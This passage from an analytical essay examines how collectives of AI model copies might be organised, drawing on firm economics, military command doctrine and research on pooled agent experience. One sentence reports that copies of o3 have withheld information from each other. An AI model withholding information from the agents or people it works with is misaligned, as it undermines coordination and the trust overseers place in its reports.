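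Aligned copies would avoid most of this. They would maintain the machines regardless of who owned them, and headquarters would have no reason to cheat the copies. Dai's fallback of independent divisions is a form of selective intervention, which is much more plausible for such copies than it was for Tenneco and Houston Oil.

However, headquarters still has to know when stepping in would help. Suppose it reviews 100 of a division's decisions a year. Overruling ten of them would gain 50 each, and overruling any of the other 90 would lose 10. If headquarters overrules eight of the ten and 18 of the 90, it gains 400 and loses 180, a net gain of 220. If each review costs 3, the reviews cost 300 in total and the policy loses 80. Cheap copies of the chief executive might cut the cost of a review to 0.3, and the policy would then gain 190. But if headquarters overruled 45 of the 90 instead of 18,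 it would lose 50 a year even with free reviews.

An aligned headquarters could stop intervening if it knew its record was that bad. This is hard to find out, because once it has overruled a decision it doesn't see what would have happened otherwise. A collective with many similar divisions could leave a random selection of them alone and compare their results with the rest. This is an advantage over most human firms, although it doesn't help with decisions that come up only once.

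Copying also can't change how outsiders react to a merger. A phone maker may be unwilling to share its plans with a screen supplier that belongs to a rival, even if the supplier's instances are honest with their own headquarters.

### The case for giant firms

Hadfield and Koh write that the obstacles that stop firms from growing seem "intrinsic" to humans. People communicate slowly, know things they can't put into words and dislike working. A developer could design AI agents without these limits. Lower coordination costs might also let one firm maintain many unrelated skills. When this happens in a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh, the economy can switch suddenly from many specialised firms to a few that operate in many industries.

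Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, examine when this would happen. They distinguish *competence*, meaning how well agents do their tasks, from *coordination*, meaning how well they work together as a firm grows. In their worked example, each member of a firm with m members produces

L × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(y − 1).

L is the firm's competence and y its coordination. The middle part is the gain from dividing the work, which levels off as the firm grows. If y is below 1, the last part shrinks with size because members spread their attention over more colleagues. Output per member is then highest when m is 1.75/(1 − y) − 1.

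| Coordination (y) | Best number of members |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 16 or 17 |
| 0.99 | 174 |
| 0.999 | 1,749 |
| 0.99999 | 174,999 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

In this model, competence doesn't affect the best firm size, so smarter copies produce more but don't form larger firms. If y rises above 1, output per member grows without limit, and one giant AI firm takes over any market with enough demand. In a small market, buyers can't absorb what such a firm would produce, so human or mixed firms may survive. Further improvements can make the giant firm smaller, because fewer agents can supply everything buyers want.

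Imas and colleagues describe these outcomes as scenarios, not forecasts, and call their formula "a little 'ad hoc'". The formula's main weakness for judging very large collectives is that y stays the same at every size. A firm of copies might coordinate almost perfectly with 1,000 members, then run into a new bottleneck at 100,000. A single y also can't account for the same copies coordinating well on separate enquiries and badly on an aircraft, as they may. Imas and colleagues say current AI is still fairly poor at coordinating, and cite the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who attributes less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents.

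### The case for smaller firms

Both of those works, which Koh co-wrote, focus on costs inside the firm, while *The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, focuses on the costs of using markets. AI agents could very cheaply learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and check that others keep to them. An agent could ask hundreds of suppliers for quotes at once, or begin negotiating a holiday rental more than a year ahead.

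By Coase's reasoning, AI's effect on firm size depends on whether the cost of supervision or the cost of buying falls further. In the earlier example, a firm made a component because supervision cost 6 and buying cost 8. If AI cuts the cost of supervision to 3 and the cost of buying to 2, the firm should now buy the component, even though supervision costs half as much as before.

Cheap agents can also make markets work worse. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of job applications. When AI can write a tailored cover letter with almost no effort from the applicant, employers receive far more letters and find it harder to choose. Sellers may also make their prices harder to compare. Price differences between sellers largely persisted after the arrival of the internet, though many economists had expected it to eliminate them. One of the five authors works for Amazon, though they state that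 the views are their own.

Klein and Wieczorek predict that AI will affect firm size differently across industries. Where knowledge is fairly stable, as in logistics and manufacturing, they expect AI to make firms larger by reducing control loss. In medicine, law and software, knowledge goes out of date quickly, and a specialist can spread the cost of keeping up over many clients. They therefore expect these industries to have small specialised firms connected by a few very large orchestrators.

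The argument about keeping up supports specialisation more than it supports small firms. If keeping a legal agent up to date costs $1 million a year, a specialist with 500 clients can cover it by charging each of them $2,000. But a conglomerate as large as all 500 clients combined could run one legal division for the same $2,000 per business. Klein and Wieczorek reply that a large firm has to coordinate its updates and is slow to replace teams that do badly. Aligned copies might not defend a failing team, but they would still have to make sure that an update in one division didn't break something in another.

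Klein and Wieczorek disclose that they founded a company that builds systems of the kind they describe, and they have not tested their prediction against data on firm sizes. Their early evidence is anecdotal and includes reports that connecting a new tool through a shared protocol takes little work. They also measure size partly by the number of employees, and by that measure a firm with ten employees that rents a million instances would be small, though it could be running a very large collective.

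### A test from outside

Gwern argues for keeping separate firms regardless of whether AI lowers internal or external costs more. He describes a firm as learning at two levels. Inside, managers plan quickly using measures such as the number of daily users, but these can be wrong, and a firm can follow them for years while becoming less useful to its customers. Outside, the market applies a slower test, because a firm that keeps losing money goes bankrupt. Bankruptcy provides very little information, since a firm may make billions of decisions and learn only that it failed, not which decisions were to blame, but the firm's mistaken measures can't change the result.

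Gwern compares this with a DeepMind experiment in which AI agents played capture the flag in a version of the video game Quake. The agents learned quickly from points they earned during each match. But an agent could collect points while its team lost, so the researchers added a slower process. After matches, they replaced less successful agents in a population of 30 with altered copies of better ones, so that match results corrected what the agents learned to pursue.

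Among human firms, this kind of selection works poorly because a successful firm can't copy itself. A new division has different people and may be nothing like the original. Patel argues that AI firms could copy whatever made them successful, in which case better ways of organising would spread much faster. He also suggests that an AI firm might give more capital and compute to departments that perform well, which would create competition inside the firm.

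Such competition helps only if the scores are right. If headquarters overvalues a kind of product, it will reward the departments that make it, and copying them will spread the mistake. Scores based on sales to outside customers are harder to get wrong. Outside prices can also reveal waste. If the collective's internal auction prices a block of compute at 30 and an outside provider charges 22 for the same block, the collective should buy from the provider and find out why its own compute costs more.

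The outside test has flaws too. Gwern notes that large firms can survive through monopoly or favourable regulation, and that a failing firm like Sears may take decades to close. A firm could also profit while harming people who are not its customers.

Having many firms also provides less protection if they all rely on the same model. Suppose 20 firms of equal size run on different models, and one adopts a disastrous plan. The industry loses a twentieth of its capacity, and the other firms can see what went wrong. If all 20 firms use copies of one model, they may all adopt the plan. Hadfield and Koh warn of such correlated errors and cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when shares lost about $1 trillion in value in 15 minutes and automated trading probably made the fall worse.

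## What does military command show about acting together?

A firm can usually wait for more information before it acts, but an army often can't, because the enemy may move first, cut its communications or feed it false reports. Armies have therefore had to work out how thousands of people can act together when nobody knows the whole situation.

### Detailed command and mission command

*Command and Control Theory*, a chapter of a US Marine Corps manual, describes two responses to this uncertainty. Under *detailed command*, headquarters tries to remove the uncertainty by collecting as much information as it can, then tells units exactly what to do. Under *mission command*, the commander sets a goal and lets subordinates choose how to reach it, so headquarters needs less information. These are two ends of a scale, and in practice commanders mix them.

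| | Detailed command | Mission command |
|---|---|---|
| Orders | Long, with instructions on method | Short, with a goal and a reason |
| Who decides | Headquarters | Whoever can see the situation |
| Flow of information | Reports go up and orders come down | Units also talk to their neighbours |
| Main weakness | Slow, and fails if links to the top break | Needs very capable subordinates |

Mission command depends on the *commander's intent*, a short statement of what an operation is for and what the situation should be when it ends. Suppose a unit has orders to capture a bridge, and the intent is to keep enemy reinforcements out of a town until noon. If the unit finds the bridge already destroyed, it cannot carry out the order, but it knows from the intent to look for other places where the enemy could cross.

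According to the U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019), a commander's statement of intent should be no longer than a brief paragraph, so that soldiers two levels down can remember it. Subordinates have a duty to depart from orders that no longer fit the situation. But they must first consider whether this would put them out of step with the rest of the force and, if there is time, ask their commander.

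The manual gives an example from the American Civil War. In April 1864, General Grant told General Sherman to break up the Confederate army under Johnston and damage the enemy's resources. Grant left the method to Sherman but asked to see his plan. Sherman replied that he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant, which showed Grant that Sherman had understood.

Mission command grew out of Napoleon's crushing defeat of the Prussian army in 1806. Prussian reformers realised afterwards that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of that staff in 1857, believed that no detailed plan was reliable after the first clash with the enemy's main force. He also warned that a commander who keeps intervening takes over other people's work until he has more than he can do. The German army wrote mission command,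 or *Auftragstaktik*, into its regulations in 1888.

### What Napoleon didn't know at Jena

The historian Martin van Creveld argued in *Command in War* (1985) that the history of command is largely "an endless quest for certainty", as quoted by the British military website Wavell Room (2023). He concluded that commanders have usually made progress more by working around the limits of their existing technology than by adopting better technology, according to a summary by the bookseller Powell's. One of his cases is the campaign in which Napoleon defeated Prussia.

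Napoleon had divided his army into corps, each with its own infantry, cavalry and artillery. The corps marched on separate roads but stayed close enough to help each other. On 14 October 1806, he attacked at Jena with 96,000 men and won. According to *October Triumph*, an account of the campaign, he went to bed convinced that he had beaten the main Prussian army.

Napoleon was wrong, because the main army was farther north at Auerstedt, where Marshal Davout had defeated it with 27,000 men, a figure from Powell's description of another book. Davout had expected to play only a secondary role, according to HistoryNet. The French won the day's decisive battle without Napoleon knowing it was happening. They could do this because a corps was a small army in itself, and Davout didn't need Napoleon's instructions to fight.

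Van Creveld argues that an organisation with too little information for its task has only two ways to keep up its performance. It can process more information, or it can redesign itself and the task so that it needs less. Napoleon's corps are an example of redesign.

With a radio, Napoleon would have known about Auerstedt, but he would still have faced uncertainty. *The Nature of Command and Control*, another chapter of the Marine Corps manual, points out that knowing where the enemy is doesn't reveal what he intends. Information also goes out of date while headquarters collects more. Suppose ten units report one after another, an hour apart, and each report has a 20% chance of becoming wrong in each hour after it arrives. When the tenth report arrives, about 4.5 of the ten will still be correct on average. If the reports came every 12 minutes, about 8.2 would still be correct.

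One campaign can't show that delegation is generally better, and Napoleon's career includes a counterexample. In August and September 1813, three of his marshals failed when they commanded armies independently. *Failure in Independent Tactical Command* concludes from his letters that he had given them adequate guidance and that they understood his way of fighting. That guidance was of little use because they lacked adequate staffs and couldn't make the transition from leading a corps to leading an army.

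### When central control works better

Some commanders have succeeded by keeping tight control. According to *The Failed Thermostat* (The Strategy Bridge, 2018), Frederick the Great of Prussia centralised planning and execution and trained his army to excel at fighting this way.

Even the German army, which made mission command famous, sometimes needed central control. In May 1940 it sent a large tank force through the Ardennes forest, where the few roads required a complicated timetable. Any departure from the plan could delay everyone behind. According to the U.S. Army manual, some commanders found their assigned routes too restrictive and failed to keep their columns in order. On the second day, General von Kleist blamed the problems on independent decisions by junior leaders and threatened offenders with the death penalty if things got worse.

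A few days later, the same force had to cross the river Meuse under fire, and its commanders expected subordinates to act on their own initiative. The French had planned for a "methodical battle" that senior officers would control closely, and couldn't react fast enough.

The march and the crossing differ because they involve different kinds of work. On a crowded road, one unit's best move depends on what all the others do, and the planners know most of the relevant facts in advance. In a battle, much depends on quickly changing facts that only the people on the spot can see. The manual recommends tighter control for operations that require many units to coordinate closely, such as landing troops by air, and looser control for pursuing a retreating enemy.

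### Would a better network remove the choice?

David Alberts and Richard Hayes argued in *Power to the Edge* (2003), published by a US Department of Defense research programme, that networks allow a large force to coordinate without central direction. Units would post what they know and look up what they need, instead of relying on headquarters to decide who needs which information. With a shared picture of the situation and a clear intent, units could coordinate their own actions, which Alberts and Hayes called self-synchronisation.

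Networking may let an army combine the knowledge of a central headquarters with the speed of local decisions. The US Office of Force Transformation called the underlying claim, that networked forces will outperform others, a "working hypothesis", in a passage quoted in Smith's *Network Centric Warfare, Command, and the Nature of War*.

Experience in Iraq and Afghanistan suggests that networks can also strengthen central control. The Strategy Bridge's *The Myth of Mission Command* describes huge staffs overseeing units as small as platoons, which have a few dozen soldiers. Senior commanders who can see every platoon are tempted to direct them all. But even with this view, they didn't always keep up with events. In an interview the article cites, the commander of the leading army division in the 2003 advance on Baghdad said he was 24 hours ahead of what his superiors knew and ordered.

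Drone swarms are a more direct test of coordination without a leader. In 2016, the US military released 103 small drones from three fighter jets, and they flew in formation and adjusted when drones joined or left. The Department of Defense said that every drone communicated with every other. That meant 5,253 pairs. A million drones would have too many pairs to manage, so a swarm that large would need a different design. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that in Ukraine, where both sides jam radio signals, software let small groups of drones, usually three, decide among themselves when each should strike.

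These swarms show that machines running the same software can divide a simple task and carry on after losses. But each machine keeps formation mostly by responding to its nearest neighbours, and the designers set the goal in advance. The swarms are therefore weak evidence about collectives whose members must interpret a broad aim and plan different parts of a long project.

### What copying makes easier

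Armies find mission command hard to practise, partly because it requires skill, trust and a shared way of thinking, which take years of joint training to develop. Even in the US Army, the doctrine differed from practice, so many soldiers found the idea "confusing or insincere", as General Townsend put it in a report by Joint Base Langley-Eustis.

Copies of one AI model have the same training from the start, so a developer needs to test only once how the model behaves when its orders no longer fit the situation. If the model has the judgement to lead a whole army, so does every copy, which would avoid a problem Napoleon had in 1813, when some of his marshals lacked that judgement. But identical training doesn't guarantee that the copies will be trustworthy subordinates, since copies of o3 have withheld information from each other.

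Intent is also much easier to pass on. A general has to reduce it to a paragraph because people forget. An instance could read the entire planning record, including the options the planner rejected and why. If that record is 50,000 tokens long, reading it from a cache costs about one cent per instance at the prices given earlier, or $10,000 for a million instances. Each instance can read the original, so no detail disappears as the order passes down the layers. This removes one cause of control loss, but instances can still misunderstand the original or disagree about what it requires.

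Commanders have long sent trusted officers to look at critical events and report back outside the usual chain of command. Griffin's *The Directed Telescope* describes these officers as extensions of the commander's own mind. A commanding AI instance could send copies of itself. It could put one in charge of every unit, which would solve Moltke's problem of the overworked commander, but each copy would still see only its own part of the battle.

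### Acting with broken links

Shared intent can keep a force working toward the same goal when communication fails, at least for some tasks. In July 1943, winds of up to 40 knots scattered 3,400 American paratroopers across Sicily, far from their drop zones. Small groups attacked whatever enemy positions they found, cut telephone lines and set up roadblocks. The U.S. Army manual reports that some German estimates put their numbers ten times too high. But each group could cause disruption without knowing what the others were doing, and a task that required them to work together, such as building a bridge, would have been much harder.

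Other tasks require agreement even when everyone understands the intent well. In March 1945, two American armies planned to meet at Paderborn and surround the German forces in the Ruhr. When resistance there stiffened, Major General Collins contacted the commander of the other army, and they agreed to meet at Lippstadt, halfway between Paderborn and the other army's leading troops. The armies met there the next day and trapped nearly 350,000 soldiers. If the two commanders hadn't been able to talk, they might have chosen sensible but different meeting places.

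Copies would face the same difficulty because, as in any team problem, they share a goal but see different things. Suppose an instance that has lost contact sees an opportunity worth 30. There is a 20% chance that a neighbour is relying on it to stay where it is, in which case the collective would lose 200 if it left. The average loss from leaving would be 40, which is more than the opportunity is worth, so the instance should stay. If it could ask, then 80% of the time it would learn that it was free to go. The collective would gain 24 on average, which it loses because the link is broken.

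Planning ahead can reduce this problem. The two instances could agree in advance where to meet if the first place is blocked, and copies could store far more such instructions than soldiers can remember. But events can combine in too many ways to list, and an enemy will look for something that isn't on the list. A collective working in ordinary data centres would rarely lose its links like this, but one that is under attack or controls machines in remote places might.

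### When every copy misreads the order

Soldiers who misunderstand an order usually do so in different ways, while copies of an AI may all make the same mistake. Suppose 1,000 subordinates receive an order, and each has a 1% chance of misreading it. The table compares people who make mistakes independently with copies that always read an order the same way.

| | Independent readers | Identical readers |
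|---|---|---|
| Average number who misread the order | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that nobody misreads it | 0.004% | 99% |
| Chance that everybody misreads it | Practically zero | 1% |

Which group is better depends on the task. On a march like the one through the Ardennes, a single unit on the wrong road may block everyone else, so identical readers are far safer. An operation like the one in Sicily can survive if ten groups out of a thousand are confused, but not if all of them are, so independent readers are safer. Real copies would fall between the two, because their contexts differ.

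The collective could also test an order on a few instances first, if it has time and any mistake would show up quickly. Or it could ask for a plan before anyone acts, as Grant did. This works if whoever gave the order checks the plan, since they know what they meant. Another copy of the model might well miss the mistake.

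## How much can pooled experience offset these costs?

Copies of a model can share their discoveries as well as their mistakes. Suppose a fault occurs once in every 100,000 hours of work. A person who works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years would have about a 55% chance of encountering it. A million instances working at once would encounter it about ten times an hour, and once one of them had solved it, the rest could use the solution.

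*Pooled experience* is what many instances learn separately, combined so that all can use it. Copying a trained worker only passes on skills it already has, while pooling adds new ones, and a larger collective has more to pool. There are four main ways to do it:

| Method | What instances send | What it preserves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared written memory | Notes or records of past work | Lessons that anyone can read, correct or delete | Finding and reading the right notes |
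| Retraining on pooled logs | Records of attempts and their results | Skills that are hard to put into words | Collecting logs, training and testing |
| Averaging weight updates | Changes to the weights, at intervals | What many copies learned, without moving the data | Sending large files, and weakening rare lessons |
| Merging trained models | Finished weights, once | Some of each model's skills | Little compute, but the gains soon level off |

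### Shared written memory

After a task, an instance writes down what worked. Another instance compares the note with similar ones in a shared store, then adds it, combines it with an older note or discards it. When a later instance starts a similar task, a search program puts the most relevant notes in its context. The model's weights stay the same, so a lesson can reach every instance within seconds.

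In an experiment in *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI* (2026), ten agents shared their experience while answering 50 questions each. The agent that went last in each round, which could use what the other nine had just learned, reached a success rate of 62%. One agent working alone needed 500 questions to do as well, so by this measure the group learned ten times as fast.

The gain from pooled experience depends heavily on finding the right record. In *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory*, Kim, He and colleagues (2026) built a shared store of records for 34 different models. On simulated household tasks, the store raised the average success rate from 47% to 55%. The rate rose to 64% when they added a program trained to predict which records would help. On web tasks, the store raised success only from 18% to 20%.

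A single instance can't read every note that a million others write. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), agents read at most five notes per task, however large the store was, so the search had to pick the right five. *SkillOS* (2026) predicts that this search will become the bottleneck as stores grow. Tidying the store helps. In one of Hu and colleagues' tests, a store that an AI manager could edit ended up with 40 notes and gave better results than one it could only add to, which ended up with 462.

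Instances can also learn from each other without sharing their raw records. In *FederatedSkill* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), agents shared only the edits they had made to their written skills, which raised success by up to 44.4% compared with learning alone. When the agents differed, a library tailored to each one did 12.2% better on average than a common library, but the experiment had only three agents. *FedSkillGit* (2026) reports that a similar system performed nearly as well as pooling everything in one place.

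### Retraining on pooled logs

An instance has to read a note every time it needs the information, and some skills are hard to describe. Retraining avoids both problems. Instances send records of their attempts to a central computer, which adjusts the model's weights to make successful actions more likely and sends the new weights to every instance.

*SOP* (2026) tested pooled experience with robots restocking grocery shelves, where people took over when a robot was about to fail. One robot took 174 minutes to reach 80% success, two took 127 and four took 72. Four robots were therefore only 2.4 times as fast as one, although *SOP* describes the scaling as roughly linear. The four used about 290 robot-minutes in total, compared with 174 for the single robot.

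*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a larger fleet that kept learning without new corrections from experts. People only reset the equipment and recorded whether each attempt had succeeded. When a robot failed, the system looked for similar moments in successful attempts by the whole fleet, and trained more on those. On one task, packing a phone and its accessories into a box, the robots succeeded 79.2% of the time after initial training by experts. The table shows the results after further training, measured on two robots that had not contributed any data.

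| Robots in the fleet | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | Below 79.2% |
| 16 | 86.7% |
| 96 | 98.3% |

The result with eight robots may have been poor because their successes were too few and too similar to cover the ways a robot could fail. Pooling may therefore help only above a minimum fleet size. Failures fell eightfold as the fleet grew only sixfold, from 16 to 96 robots. But the 96-robot figure is based on two failures in 120 trials, so the true failure rate could be as high as about 6%.

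Language models can learn from each other's attempts too. Amico, Andrade and colleagues (2025), in *Sharing is Caring*, trained eight small models on puzzles. Each model used eight sets of attempts per round, some its own and some from the others:

| Own sets | Shared sets | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 562 |
| 6 | 2 | 854 |
| 4 | 4 | 1,093 |
| 2 | 6 | 946 |

Sharing half the sets nearly doubled the reward. Sharing may not explain the whole gain, because the models that shared could also discard attempts they could learn nothing from, while the models without sharing could not. With heavier sharing, the models' results swung up and down as they learned things and forgot them. Amico and colleagues work for Gensyn, which runs a network for this kind of training.

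### Averaging updates and merging models

Copies can also learn separately and combine the changes to their weights:

1. Every copy starts with the same weights.
2. Each trains on its own data for a while.
3. A central computer averages the changes, updates the shared weights and sends them back.

Federated learning uses this method when data has to stay where it is. DiLoCo, a low-communication training method, uses a similar one to train a single model on separate groups of chips. If the groups share their changes every 100 training steps instead of every step, they communicate a hundredth as often. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) found that DiLoCo's results remain predictable as models get larger.

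Combining what many more copies learn may be harder. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) reports tests with two and four copies in which the copies' weight changes pointed in almost unrelated directions for most of the training. The average of n unrelated changes of equal size is 1/√n as large as each one, so it is half as large with four copies and a thousandth as large with a million. Averaging cancels out much of the noise, but a lesson that only one copy in a million has learned keeps a millionth of its strength. *Federation over Text* (2026) adds that combining weights can take substantial resources and may not capture abstract ways of reasoning.

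Merging combines models only once, after each has finished its own training. Patel's "mega-Sundar", which absorbs what its copies have learned, would be a far more ambitious version. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, evaluated 10,866 merged models. They combined up to nine specialists in subjects such as algebra, chemistry and programming, and found that the average prediction error follows

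error = floor + A/(k + b).

Here k is the number of models, A is a constant and b is a small correction. If b is zero, merging five models closes 80% of the gap between a single model and the floor, and merging nine closes 89%. Adding more models could close at most the remaining 11%, but starting with a larger model lowers the floor. Merging did nearly as well as training one model on all the subjects together and used almost no compute. However, results from nine models can't establish whether the formula holds for thousands.

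### How much does a million times more experience help?

Retraining has diminishing returns too. In many areas of machine learning, error falls roughly as a power of the amount of data:

error ∝ data^(−a).

The table shows how many times smaller the error becomes for different values of a.

| Exponent (a) | 10 times the data | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 2 | 4 |
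| 0.2 | 1.6 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 16 | 251 |

If a is 0.1, halving the error takes 1,024 times as much data, and a million times as much data reduces it only to a quarter. That reduction can still be very valuable in long tasks. An instance that makes a fatal mistake in 1% of steps finishes a 100-step task 37% of the time. At an error rate of 0.25%, it finishes 78% of the time.

The exponent varies by task and can also shrink as data accumulates. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) found an exponent of about 0.4 for predicting a car's path. At that exponent, going from 8,192 hours of driving data to about 8,400 should cut the error by 1%. But the paper estimates that a 1% cut would take about 4,000 more hours, and a 3% cut about 29,000 more. Those estimates imply an effective exponent of only 0.02 to 0.03 over that range.

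Pooling more of the same experience adds little. Suppose a job involves 10,000 equally common kinds of problem, and each instance meets 100 problems a day. One instance meets about 100 kinds on the first day. A hundred instances together meet about 6,300 kinds, and a thousand meet practically all of them. Another 999,000 instances would add almost nothing new unless the world changes or the collective takes on different work.

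Experiments also show that pooled experience helps an agent less when it overlaps with the agent's own. In web tasks studied by Hu and colleagues, sharing increased the proportion of steps agents got right by 4.1 percentage points when an agent had no experience of its own with a website. The gain fell to 1.3 points when the agent's own records covered about half the relevant sites, and disappeared when they covered nearly all of them. Unusual contributors can matter more than prolific ones. In the household tasks studied by Kim, He and colleagues, 31 of the 34 models supplied only 1.4% of the shared store but 32% of the records that agents retrieved.

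### Delays and bad lessons

Once a collective is large, updating its instances may take much longer than discovering a fault. A million instances would first encounter the fault described at the start of this section after about six minutes. If a note about it reached every instance a minute later, the collective would rarely repeat the failure. If the instances had to wait a month for retrained weights, the collective would fail about 7,200 more times. Ten million instances would find the fault in 36 seconds but would still wait a month for the new weights. The collective could send a note immediately and include the lesson in the next round of training.

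Updating as often as possible isn't always best, though. With 16 robots packing phones, the system in *Learning from Fleet Experience* succeeded 86.7% of the time when it sent out new weights every 500 training steps. The success rate was 80.0% with updates every 1,500 steps and 75.0% with updates every 100 steps. The 100-step updates may have done worse because the robots gathered too little experience with each version.

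Lessons can also interfere with each other. A rule that suits one customer may be wrong for another, and some of Hu and colleagues' agents followed other users' preferences even though each preference was labeled with its user and the agents had been told not to. Retraining can also cause interference, because the same weights store many skills and improving one may damage another.

A developer therefore has to test each new version before release. To be 95% sure that it ruins fewer than one task in a million, testers need about three million tasks in a row without a failure. A million instances could do this with three tasks each, so a large collective can do much more testing than a small one. But extra instances can't speed up a test for harm that takes months to appear.

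Faulty lessons do more damage when every agent uses them. When Hu and colleagues replaced human demonstrations in the agents' records with the agents' own, less reliable attempts, performance fell by 5.9 percentage points for agents with shared memory and by 1.5 points for agents using only their own records. The comparison exaggerates the danger of sharing, because the agents' own records came from other websites and so had less effect on the task, whether helpful or harmful.

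Pooling can also help catch bad lessons. *SkillClaw* (2026) argues that one user's records rarely contain enough evidence to tell a general improvement from a fix that suits one case, but that records from many users can contain enough. If a harmful note has a 5% chance of passing one check, its chance of passing three independent checks is one in 8,000. If the three checkers are copies of the same model and all reason alike, the chance stays at 5%.

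### Does the benefit outgrow the cost?

Larger collectives produce more per instance only if the benefit of pooled experience grows faster than the coordination overhead. Suppose, optimistically, that pooling experience among N instances multiplies each one's output by N^0.1, which is about a fourfold gain when N is a million. The table shows output per instance as a multiple of what one instance produces alone, calculated by dividing this gain by the extra time that coordination takes.

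| Coordination overhead | 1,000 instances | 1,000,000 instances |
|---|---|---|
| Each task takes 25% longer at any size | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| Each doubling of the collective adds 5% of the original time | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Contention of 0.1% | 1.0 | 0.004 |
| Keeping every pair consistent, with k = 10⁻⁸ | 2.0 | 0.0004 |

The top row could describe instances that answer separate questions and look up a few notes each time. The next row is closer to a well-designed hierarchy, whose number of layers grows with the logarithm of its size. In that row, output per instance would fall to 0.5 with a million instances if there were no learning, but with pooled experience it rises.

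Pooled experience can't offset the overhead in the last two rows, which eventually grows much faster than N^0.1. In Gunther's formula with k at 10⁻⁸, learning raises the best number of workers from 10,000 to only about 11,000, or to about 15,000 if the learning exponent is 0.4 instead of 0.1.

Even in the second row, the benefit lasts only while experience keeps making instances more productive. An instance that completes 80% of its tasks can raise its output by at most a quarter if it avoids every failure. With that cap, output per instance would be only 0.6 in a collective of a million. For growth to remain beneficial, lessons would have to make instances faster or able to do work they couldn't do before.

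A small collective can also build up experience by working for longer. Ten instances working for 100 days collect as many days of experience as 1,000 instances do in one day, and each has far fewer colleagues to coordinate with. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that small teams can beat larger ones over a long series of tasks if their memory helps them reuse more of what they have learned. A large collective gains most when it needs the lessons soon, for example because conditions are changing quickly.

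Pooling experience doesn't require a single giant organisation. If 1,000 separate firms used the same model and agreed to share their lessons, each could learn from all the others without fitting its work into a common plan.
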